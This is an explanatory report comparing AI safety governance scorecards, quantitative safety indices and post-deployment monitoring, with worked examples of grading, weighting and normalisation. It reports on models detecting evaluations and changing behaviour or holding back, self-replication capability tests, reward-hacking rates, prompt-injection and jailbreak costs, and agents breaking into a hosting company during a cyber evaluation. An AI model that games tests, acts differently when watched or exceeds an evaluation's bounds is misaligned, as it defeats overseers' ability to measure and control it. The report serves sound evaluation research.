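# Static Testing and Real-Time Monitoring of AI Safety: Governance Indicators and Quantitative Safety Indices Compared

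## What is measured, and when

Measuring AI safety means gathering evidence about how much harm artificial intelligence could do, how much it already does, and how well its makers guard against it. Companies use this evidence when deciding whether to release a product, and governments use it when writing rules. Some people collect it by grading companies' safety policies. Others give an AI tasks that resemble steps in building a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and may combine the scores into a single figure. Still others monitor products in everyday use for signs of abuse.

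Most of this work is only a few years old. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, published the first version of its safety framework in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade AI companies, first appeared in November 2024. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes even the common terminology as nascent, so the terms need some care before anyone can compare the measures.

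### Models, systems and companies

A model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A system is the model together with its instructions, the tools it can use, the filters that screen requests and answers, and the interface through which people reach it. A developer can change the risk without changing the model, for example by connecting it to a web browser or loosening a filter. People outside the company can also change the risk. Attackers may find a new way around the filters, or clinics may start asking a general chatbot for medical advice. A post-deployment change is any change after release that alters the risk, whether in the model, the system around it, its users, its attackers or its environment.

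A capability is something a model can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. RepliBench, a set of tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures capabilities that a model would need in order to copy itself to other computers without permission: getting money and computing power, installing itself on a new machine, and keeping its access. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at the early stages and struggled with the later ones. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate spontaneously, or necessarily that it could succeed outside the test.

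Each kind of test has its own characteristic weakness. A low score on a capability test may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough, which is why they put work into elicitation, the effort to bring out the most that a model can do. A propensity test, for example of whether a model gives honest answers, has to catch the model behaving as it normally would. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can spoil this. According to the release that accompanied the second International AI Safety Report (2026), some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. (A model might also hold back on a capability test for the same reason, so the problem does not stay neatly on one side.)

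Capabilities and propensities are properties of models and systems, while practices are things companies do. Practices include letting outsiders test models, protecting whistleblowers, and having a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Good practices ought to make harmful products less likely, but they don't guarantee a safe model, and a careless company can still release a harmless one.

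All of these are indirect indicators of safety. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats catastrophic risk as what social scientists call a construct, something that people can't observe directly and must infer from indicators they can observe, much as a statistician estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending from a criminal record. A measure is valid if it reflects the construct it is meant to reflect, and reliable if it gives consistent results across evaluators and contexts. Reliability is much easier to achieve than validity. For example, any two clerks will agree on whether a company has published a safety framework, but a customer may learn very little from their answer about whether the company's chatbot is safe.

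### From governance indicators to real-time monitoring

A governance indicator is a recorded fact or expert grade about what a company or country does to manage AI risk. For example, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that at least twelve companies had published safety frameworks.

A quantitative safety index combines several measurements of a model's capability or safety into one number, or a few, by a stated rule. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety and governance organisation, computes a separate index for each of cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The indices draw on tests of models from fifteen developers.

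A static test, or one-off evaluation, examines a fixed version of a model on a chosen set of tasks at one time. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), for example, tests the version named in its title. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, commissioned the work and agreed the fee in advance. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no power to revise the findings. That arrangement affects how far to trust the results, but DeepSeek's next version will still need its own test. A coverage failure occurs when a fault was already there at release but the tests did not look for it or sampled too thinly to find it. It is easy to mistake for a post-deployment change, because both come to light only after release.

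Periodic retesting means repeating static tests on a schedule or after a defined event. Anthropic's 2023 framework, as Kasirzadeh describes it, called for the company to evaluate a model again each time the computing power used to train it grew fourfold.

Continuous monitoring is the ongoing measurement of a deployed system's behaviour in actual use. For example, a company might keep sampling conversations with its chatbot and counting attempts at fraud. Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more broadly, to mean any type of measurement after deployment, potentially but not necessarily continuous, so a single field study would count. One participant in the workshops behind their report asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", and the same question applies to most products described as continuous.

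Real-time monitoring is continuous monitoring whose results arrive soon enough to stop or limit the harm they reveal. A filter that reads a chatbot's answer as it is generated, and cuts it off before the user has a recipe for nerve gas, works in real time, but the monthly fraud count probably does not. Whether monitoring counts as real-time depends on its detection delay, the time between a harmful event or change and its discovery, relative to how fast the harm unfolds. A weekly review might be quick enough to break up a slow propaganda campaign, while a one-minute delay would be far too long when an AI agent is deleting a company's database.

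### Two questions in one contrast

What somebody measures and when they measure it are separate questions. People often combine them when they contrast "traditional indicators" with "quantitative indices", as if the former were slow judgements about companies and the latter live readings of danger. The research organisation RAND also combines them in its plan for a *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which calls existing assessments "mostly static and descriptive" and finds them short of structured, real-time metrics. The phrase criticises both the timing of the assessments ("static") and their form ("descriptive"), and fixing one would not fix the other.

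*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria and gave them scores between 8% and 34%. A developer that adopted every leading practice among its peers would have reached 54%, three times the median. These percentages are calculated by a stated rule, but they are governance indicators under the definitions used here because they describe documents as they stood when they were scored.

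The table below sorts measures by what they measure and when. "Once" means any single exercise, and "continuously" means new observations keep arriving with no fixed gap between rounds.

| | Once | At intervals | Continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Practices** | *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Future of Life Institute: AI Safety Index, twice a year | – |
| **Test results** | Concordia AI: assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Concordia AI: Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, quarterly | – |
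| **Behaviour in use** | WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots | OpenAI's regular reports on malicious uses it has disrupted | Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in conversations with Claude |

Some of these placements are debatable. Clio belongs in the last column only as long as Anthropic keeps running it on new conversations. If it were run on a single batch, it would belong with WildChat. Some instruments also fit more than one row. The Future of Life Institute's experts look mainly at company conduct, but their evidence includes benchmark results, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers company policies and safety benchmarks in the same chapter. Readers of either have to check which kind of evidence supports each claim.

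The cell for practices is empty because there is little to observe between a company's decisions to change its policy, although a program that flagged every edit to a published safety framework could easily fill it. Somebody could fill the cell for test results by sending the same test questions to a live service around the clock. RAND's planned observatory nearly fits this second cell. It will be a continuously updated catalogue of AI tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins or predict how viruses mutate, and will eventually search the web for new ones. It doesn't quite fit because a language model will first screen the tools from technical descriptions, with experts reviewing the results. An up-to-date list of what the tools could do is useful (an earlier index from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", its level of high concern), but it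 contains no information about what anybody is doing with them.

Changing what is measured is harder than changing how often it is measured. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk. Running the benchmarks more often does not close that gap.

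### Two hard cases

A quantitative safety index can be recomputed every quarter by running the same tests on the latest models. This periodic retesting does not measure how deployed systems behave in actual use, even though it produces a chart of scores over time and Concordia AI calls its own quarterly exercise a monitoring platform. A model that has not changed will keep roughly the same scores, so the index rises or falls mainly because developers have released new models. If criminals discovered, two weeks into the quarter, a phrase that switched off a popular chatbot's refusals, the index would stay flat until somebody added the phrase to the tests.

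Unlike a single test, retesting may reveal that a developer has quietly changed the model behind an unchanged product name, because the same tests are run again on the live service. However, the results can take months to appear. Concordia AI announced its report for the first quarter of 2026 in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, on 29 May, about two months after the quarter had ended.

The other hard case is a dashboard that follows news about AI hour by hour, because on speed alone it might count as real-time monitoring. The business school IMD runs a dashboard of this kind for its *AI Safety Clock*, drawing on more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. The clock's published reading changes much less often than the feed. IMD moved it two minutes closer to midnight after reviewing the six months from October 2025 to March 2026.

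*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the monitor's aim as tracking incidents "in real time". The software runs once a day on events that are one to four days old, a delay the OECD chose so that newspapers have time to cover a story. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and everything else. The page gives two different figures for the number classified as incidents or hazards, about ten a day and about thirty a day.

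This is second-hand evidence about behaviour in use. The OECD itself thinks reported incidents are likely only a subset of the total. Harms that journalists don't hear of are not counted, and if editors lost interest in AI, the count would fall even if the harm continued. The monitor therefore measures press coverage daily, which is useful, but it doesn't meet the definition of continuous monitoring because it does not observe any deployed system. For most harms it would not qualify as real-time either, since a four-day-old news story seldom arrives in time to stop the harm.

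An indicator that changes every week may consist entirely of forecasts, with no observations of an AI system. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a group of AI models searches the web each week and estimates the probability of various catastrophes.

### Which decision, and how old the evidence

A measure's usefulness depends on which decision it is meant to inform and how old the evidence may be by then. A pension fund that wants to know which AI companies take safety seriously can use grades that are several months old. The Future of Life Institute, which describes its index as biannual, stopped collecting evidence for the summer 2026 edition on 3 June and published it in July, so a reader late in the year will be relying on evidence about six months old. That is usually tolerable, though a company can quickly drop a safety pledge after the evidence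 is collected.

A hospital about to install DeepSeek V4 Pro needs results for the version it will run. If "0813" stands for 13 August, as DeepSeek's version labels generally do, Concordia AI's assessment came out fifteen weeks after the version it describes. The hospital also needs to know whether DeepSeek has replaced that version since, and whether its own instructions and filters match the ones in the test. Someone responsible for cutting off accounts during a cyberattack needs evidence that is seconds or minutes old, so they can't use the grades or the assessment.

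More recent evidence is not always the better choice. A company deciding whether to release a model for the first time has no record of public use, so it has to rely on tests.

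## How governance indicators are made and what they show

Most people who grade AI companies choose a list of practices, gather evidence about each company and score it against a rubric. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) traces this method to researchers who in 2023 scored major developers against a proposal for the EU AI Act. Later scorecards differ in where they get their indicators and how they turn evidence into scores, but they nearly always find wide gaps between companies.

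### From documents to grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff selected nine companies using an 11 April public ranking of AI models and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia should each have at least one company. They then chose 37 indicators, 35 of them from the previous edition. The two new ones cover military work and how companies respond when their products cause serious harm.

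The indicators fall into six domains. Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders check the tests. Current Harms (9) combines benchmark scores with indicators on privacy, incidents and military use. Safety Frameworks (4) covers the company's published safety policies. Existential Safety (4) covers its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance and Accountability (4) covers company structure and whistleblowing. Information Sharing (10) includes whether the company publishes its chatbot's standing instructions and how it lobbies on safety laws.

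The staff relied mainly on public evidence, such as research papers, news reports and system cards (the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and limits). They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The staff sorted all of this into grading sheets with a column for each company. On the sheet for biological and chemical risks, the column for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists the tests the company ran, how many questions some of them had and how well human experts did, while the column for Mistral Large 3 reads "Not Mentioned".

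Seven outside reviewers received the sheets on 3 June, the cutoff date for evidence. Each graded every company only in the domains that matched their expertise, using letter grades and an absolute standard. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they chose. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight. It kept the individual reviewers' grades confidential.

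| | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| **OpenAI** | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| **Google DeepMind** | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| **Meta** | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| **Z.ai** | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
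| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| **xAI** | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| **DeepSeek** | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| **Mistral** | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

### Rounding and weights

The letters stand for numbers on the American grade-point scale, where a B is 3.0 and an F is 0. Anthropic's six letters are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but the institute printed 2.66. The gap is probably due to rounding, because the institute seems to average the unrounded domain scores and to give a letter only when a score reaches that letter's value. Anthropic's 2.66 is therefore a C+, although it is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). Rounding down this way can make a letter's value up to 0.4 points lower than the domain score, or up to 0.7 points lower when the letter is an F. For all nine companies, the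 average calculated from the letters is below the printed score.

Small changes in score can therefore look large. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31, a C+, in December 2025 and 2.28 this summer. The table in the summer report shows this 0.03 drop as a fall to a C, with a downward arrow, although the report's text still gives a C+. xAI's score fell much more, from 1.17 to 0.65.

Weighting the domains equally is a value judgement too. Governance has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten, yet each domain makes up a sixth of the total score. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, one governance indicator would affect a company's overall score two and a half times as much as one information-sharing indicator. Existential Safety matters most to Anthropic's result, since the company's grades in the other five domains average 2.80. Someone who thinks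 human extinction from AI is far-fetched might drop that domain. Based on the published letter grades, doing so would raise Anthropic's score by a quarter of a point and leave the top four and bottom three companies in the same order.

Four of the nine indicators in Current Harms are benchmark results, such as those from Stanford's HELM Safety, so there is no sharp line between governance indicators and quantitative safety indices. However, reviewers have no stated rule for combining these scores. They read them alongside other evidence and decide how much they matter. OpenAI had some of the strongest benchmark scores, but reviewers also weighed lawsuits alleging that its chatbot had contributed to a user's death, and it got a C. If the institute replaced its reviewers with a formula in this domain, which makes up a sixth of the index, much of the domain would be a quantitative safety index.

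### Narrower scorecards

A broad index can't examine any one document in much depth. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) instead covers only the safety frameworks of twelve companies. The study comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that has rated companies' risk management since 2024. SaferAI first based its ratings on everything a company had published, but later used only the frameworks because large companies publish more, which could bias the scores in their favour.

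Their 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One is whether the company has said how much risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. The researchers scored every framework on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), scoring "we may consider" lower than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company or critic can dispute any of them, which isn't possible with the confidential grades behind the AI Safety Index.

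Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are very low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, as the researchers acknowledge. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative. On risk governance, a company that copied its peers' best provisions would reach 75%, against a median of 20%, so good provisions exist but most companies have not adopted them. On risk analysis, which includes setting a tolerable level of risk, companies have little to copy, because even the best provisions together reach only 28%.

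SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top on safety frameworks. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would provide, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this domain, and its own panel did only the grading. They disagree about lower-ranked companies. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes its threat scenarios in more detail, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. The institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C for its framework and Meta a C-. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which finished third with 24%.

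*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only openness. It scored thirteen developers of large general-purpose models on 100 kinds of disclosure, from the sources of training data to the water used in training. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024.

A company could have disclosed as much in 2025 as in 2024 and still scored lower, because the indicators changed. Only 9 of the 100 are the same, 55 are new, and the team adapted the other 36 from old ones, often to make them stricter. There are still signs that companies became less transparent. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*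 (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

Developers also rank differently on transparency than in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic, first in the index, is in a middle group that averages 36 on transparency. DeepSeek, which the institute's panel failed, is in the same group with 32. The two results are compatible because a developer can publish a good deal about how it built a model and still have no plan for preventing its misuse. IBM's transparency score of 95 is good evidence of how much it tells customers, but not of whether its models are safe.

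Other indices, such as the AGILE Index, compare AI governance across countries. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, scored 135 countries and jurisdictions and found an average of about 35 out of 100. Where governments had active frameworks, the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases. The scores record whether governance measures exist and what they contain, not whether they work, according to the accompanying methodology, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026). They also don't cover companies or individual AI systems, so a country with strict rules can be home to a careless developer. Mistral, for example, came last in the AI Safety Index even though it is based in the European Union, which the Future of Life Institute calls a leader in AI safety regulation. Some country scores are also based partly on other indices,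 whose errors can carry over. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) draws on indices from Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund, among others. On one of its scales, a government earns 5 points out of 10 for announcing an AI regulatory body, even if that body has not yet done anything.

### What no test of a model can reveal

The best argument for governance indicators is that some of the most important facts about AI safety are about people, such as who in a company has the power to stop a model's release. Testing the model does not reveal this, and finding a dangerous capability protects nobody unless someone has both the authority and a reason to act on the result. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, OpenAI's leadership can override the company's own Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear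 which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies they studied did not mention internal audit in their frameworks, and that only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer.

The same is true of whistleblowing. Employees may know about a skipped test or a misleading statement to a regulator long before outsiders do, and whether they speak up depends partly on how earlier whistleblowers were treated. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

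Broken commitments are perhaps the clearest case of a change that benchmarks don't detect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Anthropic's February 2026 framework, for example, makes a pause depend partly on what competitors do. That change would not have affected Claude's benchmark scores, so somebody had to compare the old framework with the new one to notice it.

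Outsiders also have difficulty seeing when things happen inside a company. OpenAI told the institute that external testers had finished testing its model only after a period of broad use within the company, a sequence that no benchmark score could have shown.

### How far to trust the grades

Most of the evidence comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify individual claims and assumes that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling a company that does little from one that merely publishes little. The four companies that did not answer the survey took the bottom four places, perhaps because careless companies ignore surveys, or perhaps because reviewers had less to credit without their answers. Not answering also counts against a company directly, because one of the ten Information Sharing indicators is whether it answered. Answering may not raise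 a score much on its own, since Z.ai answered and finished only one hundredth of a point above Alibaba Cloud, which did not. Participation looks more important in the transparency index, where Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

Critics can also object to the judges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that prominent members of its panel share that concern. The choice of indicators also reflects it, since companies can gain credit for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company may reject that ban and still take great care with its products. The panel's outlook probably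 affects the harshness of the grades more than the ranking, since the order at the top stays the same when Existential Safety is removed.

Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open-source developers. The company publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that business customers can adapt a model and add their own safety controls. The complaint has some merit, because one indicator rewards companies for stopping users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and stopping them is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But a company with open weights can still publish a safety framework. Mistral promised one at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 and, as Stelling and colleagues note, has not published it.

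A company's written policy may also be weak evidence of what it does. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a limit of their method, which takes frameworks at face value. The method can therefore overrate a company that makes detailed promises and breaks them, or underrate one that works carefully but writes little down. The AI Safety Index does better because its reviewers also look at incidents, lawsuits and how companies have treated whistleblowers, though they still depend on what has become public.

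Some of this evidence goes out of date faster than the rest. Anthropic's 34% describes a framework that the company replaced in February 2026. Adams and colleagues published their country scores in July 2026 using data that ended in September 2025, but that gap matters less because legislatures act slowly. Grades for risk assessment become outdated much faster because they concern particular models. The institute's panel judged OpenAI on GPT-5.5, but OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, before the grades came out.

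The Future of Life Institute named OpenAI the leader in Risk Assessment, with a C+, on evidence that closed on 3 June. Less than six weeks later, as the evaluation organisation METR has reported, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, which made the result look awkward. OpenAI had led only narrowly, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind also received a C+. The grade was modest, and lower than the B that OpenAI and Anthropic had each earned for risk assessment in the Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

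The institute never claimed that its grades predict incidents, and a single break-in could not refute a ranking of nine companies. A fair test would need several years of incident data from all nine, adjusted for how many agents each company runs and how readily it discloses accidents. A company can also examine its models more thoroughly than its rivals and still lose control of an experiment. The institute had already identified the general area of weakness. It described the period of internal use before outside testing as largely unassessed, and advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

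The incident is evidence against reading OpenAI's first place in Risk Assessment as a sign that it was the company least likely to have an accident. The warning about internal use was in the commentary, so readers who looked only at the letter grades would have missed it. The indicator on dangerous-capability tests excluded internal deployments because companies disclose too little about them. More recent evidence of the same kind would probably not have changed the grade, because even if the institute had collected documents until the day before the attack, its reviewers would still have relied on what OpenAI chose to publish about its tests.

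## How quantitative safety indices are built

Anyone with access to a model can test it, however little its developer publishes. Builders of quantitative safety indices therefore avoid the biggest problem with scorecards, which is their dependence on what companies disclose. But they still have to decide which tests to use and how to put the results on one scale, weight them and combine them. Any of these decisions can change which model looks safest.

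### From test results to one number

Most indices start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as a list of harmful requests and a count of how many the model refuses. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a simple example, the Risk Index on a dashboard that the group launched in late 2025. It uses six benchmarks:

- how useful the model is for answering virology questions that could serve medicine or weapons
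- how well it resists jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards
- how overconfident it is on difficult academic questions
- how easily someone can pressure it into lying
- how often it plans or deceives in text-based scenarios
- how often it chooses harmful actions in text adventure games

None of them tests how well a model can attack a computer network, so a model could become much better at hacking without its Risk Index changing.

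The builder then normalises the results, putting them on a common scale. This step alone can change scores. Suppose three models refuse 60%, 80% and 90% of harmful requests. If the builder sets the worst model at 0 and the best at 100, the 80% model scores 67. Adding a fourth model that refuses only 20% raises the 80% model's score to 86, although its behaviour has not changed. Fixed endpoints avoid this. The Center for AI Safety uses a scale from 0 to 100 on which lower scores are safer, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score at the launch, 33.6.

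The next step is to weight the tests. The Center for AI Safety gives its six tests equal weight by taking a plain average. A model that did 30 points better on overconfidence and 30 points worse on virology would therefore keep the same Risk Index, though most people would worry much more about the virology result. Some builders would give virology a larger weight for that reason, but they would then have to defend the exact figure.

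The rule for combining the scores can decide the ranking even when everyone agrees on the tests and the weights. Take two models with safety scores on two tests, where higher is better:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 90 | 40 | 65 | 60 | 40 |
| **Model B** | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

Model A has the higher arithmetic mean, but Model B has the higher geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together (√(90 × 40) = 60) and is lower when the scores are uneven. Model B is far ahead if only the lower score counts. Model A also loses its lead on the arithmetic mean if Test 1 is given a weight below 44%.

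The right rule depends on whether strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Averaging the scores seems reasonable if the tests measure how often a chatbot is rude and how often it gets facts wrong. But if they measure resistance to two ways of extracting a weapons recipe, an attacker will use the one that works, so the lower score is more informative than either mean.

Finally, the builder has to maintain the index by testing new models and replacing tests that are no longer useful. Each replacement makes it harder to compare figures from year to year, as with the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

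### Concordia AI's four risk indices

An index that combines what a model can do with how well it behaves can be hard to interpret, since a weak model and a well-guarded one may get the same score. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform therefore scores the two separately. In each of four domains (cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control), a model gets a Capability Score for what it can do and a Safety Score for how well it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or stays honest. A Risk Index then combines the two scores, rating models with high capability and low safety as the riskiest.

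In biology, for example, one capability test measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. In the platform's first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025, four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, did better than human experts on this test. That skill could help terrorists as well as legitimate biologists, so it matters whether models refuse harmful requests. On one safety test, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful biological requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

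The formula for combining capability and safety can matter as much as the choice of mean. Suppose Model X scores 90 for capability and 80 for safety, while Model Y scores 50 for both. Subtracting safety from capability gives X a risk of 10 and Y a risk of 0, so X is riskier. Multiplying capability by the share of safety that is missing gives X 18 (90 × 0.2) and Y 25 (50 × 0.5), so Y is riskier. With subtraction, a highly capable model can still score as risky despite good safeguards. Multiplication gives safeguards more weight, and a model with perfect safety would have zero risk however capable it was. That score seems too low when anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

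The first report found record Risk Indices in all four domains. Over a year, the highest index had risen by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. These figures are less alarming than they look because they track a cumulative maximum, the highest index of any model released so far, which cannot fall even if every developer's next model is safer.

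The 50% rise therefore means that the worst model so far scored 50% higher than the worst model a year earlier. It doesn't mean that the typical model had become 50% riskier, or that a catastrophe had become 50% more likely. Indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four domains. Those for xAI's Grok models rose sharply on loss of control, and those for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply on biological risks. Indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry. The maximum is useful to a government worried about what the most dangerous available model can do, while individual scores are more useful to a business choosing a model.

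Keeping the domains separate has since proved useful. Concordia AI announced its report for the first quarter of 2026 under the headline that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. A single index covering all four domains would have averaged those two trends and might have shown a mild improvement.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and announced in August that its risk indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a key threshold. This rise is far larger than the increases in the first report. A new version of an index can raise scores even when models are no more dangerous, so how much of the rise reflects greater danger depends partly on whether the older models were scored under the same rules as the new ones. The safest comparison is between models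 scored under the same version.

### Cheating agents and the price of a jailbreak

Some organisations publish their test results without combining them into one overall score. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in late 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, run each new model release on them and publish every result. The attacks used in the benchmarks come from public competitions in which people try to make models misbehave.

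The separate results show how much a ranking depends on the test. On reward hacking, where an AI agent cheats to get a good score without doing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, cheating in 0.8% of runs, according to the news site iAfrica, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch. On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. The prompt injection result probably matters more for a company whose agents read emails from strangers.

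Models from the same developer can also differ widely. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. A company-wide grade hides that difference, and a customer who switches to the smaller model to save money may not know that it cheats more often.

A score's definition matters as much as its size. For chemical misuse, Gray Swan reports the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt, which is 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making fifteen attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time against Neon and 19% against Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, since some attackers learn from failure and others keep repeating a method that will never work. Still, a low single-attempt rate can mean a fairly high chance of success for someone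 who has time to try repeatedly.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures persistence more directly, by estimating how much money an attacker would need. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, built a toolkit that automatically recombines the basic components of known jailbreaks, then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It calculated the cost of using the toolkit to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyber attacks.

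For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain, and $24 was enough for cyber attacks alone. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. Because that is a lower limit, the leaderboard doesn't show which of the two is harder to break.

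These prices would be awkward to put into an ordinary index because the score depends heavily on the scale. Grok's $58 scores 0.4 out of 100 on a linear scale from $0 to $14,000, but 43 on a logarithmic scale from $1 to $14,000, where every tenfold increase counts the same. Averaging the prices would be worse, because the average across the four models is above $7,000, while an attacker who can choose among them needs only $58. FAR.AI similarly argues that the whole ecosystem's security greatly depends on the weakest model attackers can reach.

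The prices are also based on a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert who learned from what worked could find ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The prices cover only getting past the safeguards, so someone who gets a chemical recipe out of Grok for $58 still has to obtain the ingredients and carry out the synthesis.

### A clock set by judgement

The IMD AI Safety Clock also produces a single number, but IMD publishes no rule for turning evidence into minutes, so the clock is not a quantitative safety index in the sense used here. IMD's researchers follow news about how sophisticated AI is, how independently it can act and how far it can affect the physical world. They also look at regulation and company policies, then combine all of this with expert opinion. The clock first read 29 minutes to midnight, where midnight stands for uncontrolled artificial general intelligence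 causing significant harm. Its latest reading is 18 minutes.

Nobody outside IMD can work out how much any event contributed to those 11 minutes. For the latest reading, IMD cites developments including the release of four major models in 25 days, the spread of AI agents in business, and the Trump administration's pressure on AI companies to remove safety guardrails. Two careful people could read the same list and one could set the clock at 10 minutes, the other at 25. The scale is also hard to interpret, because there's no reason to think that moving from 29 to 28 minutes means the same as moving from 2 to 1.

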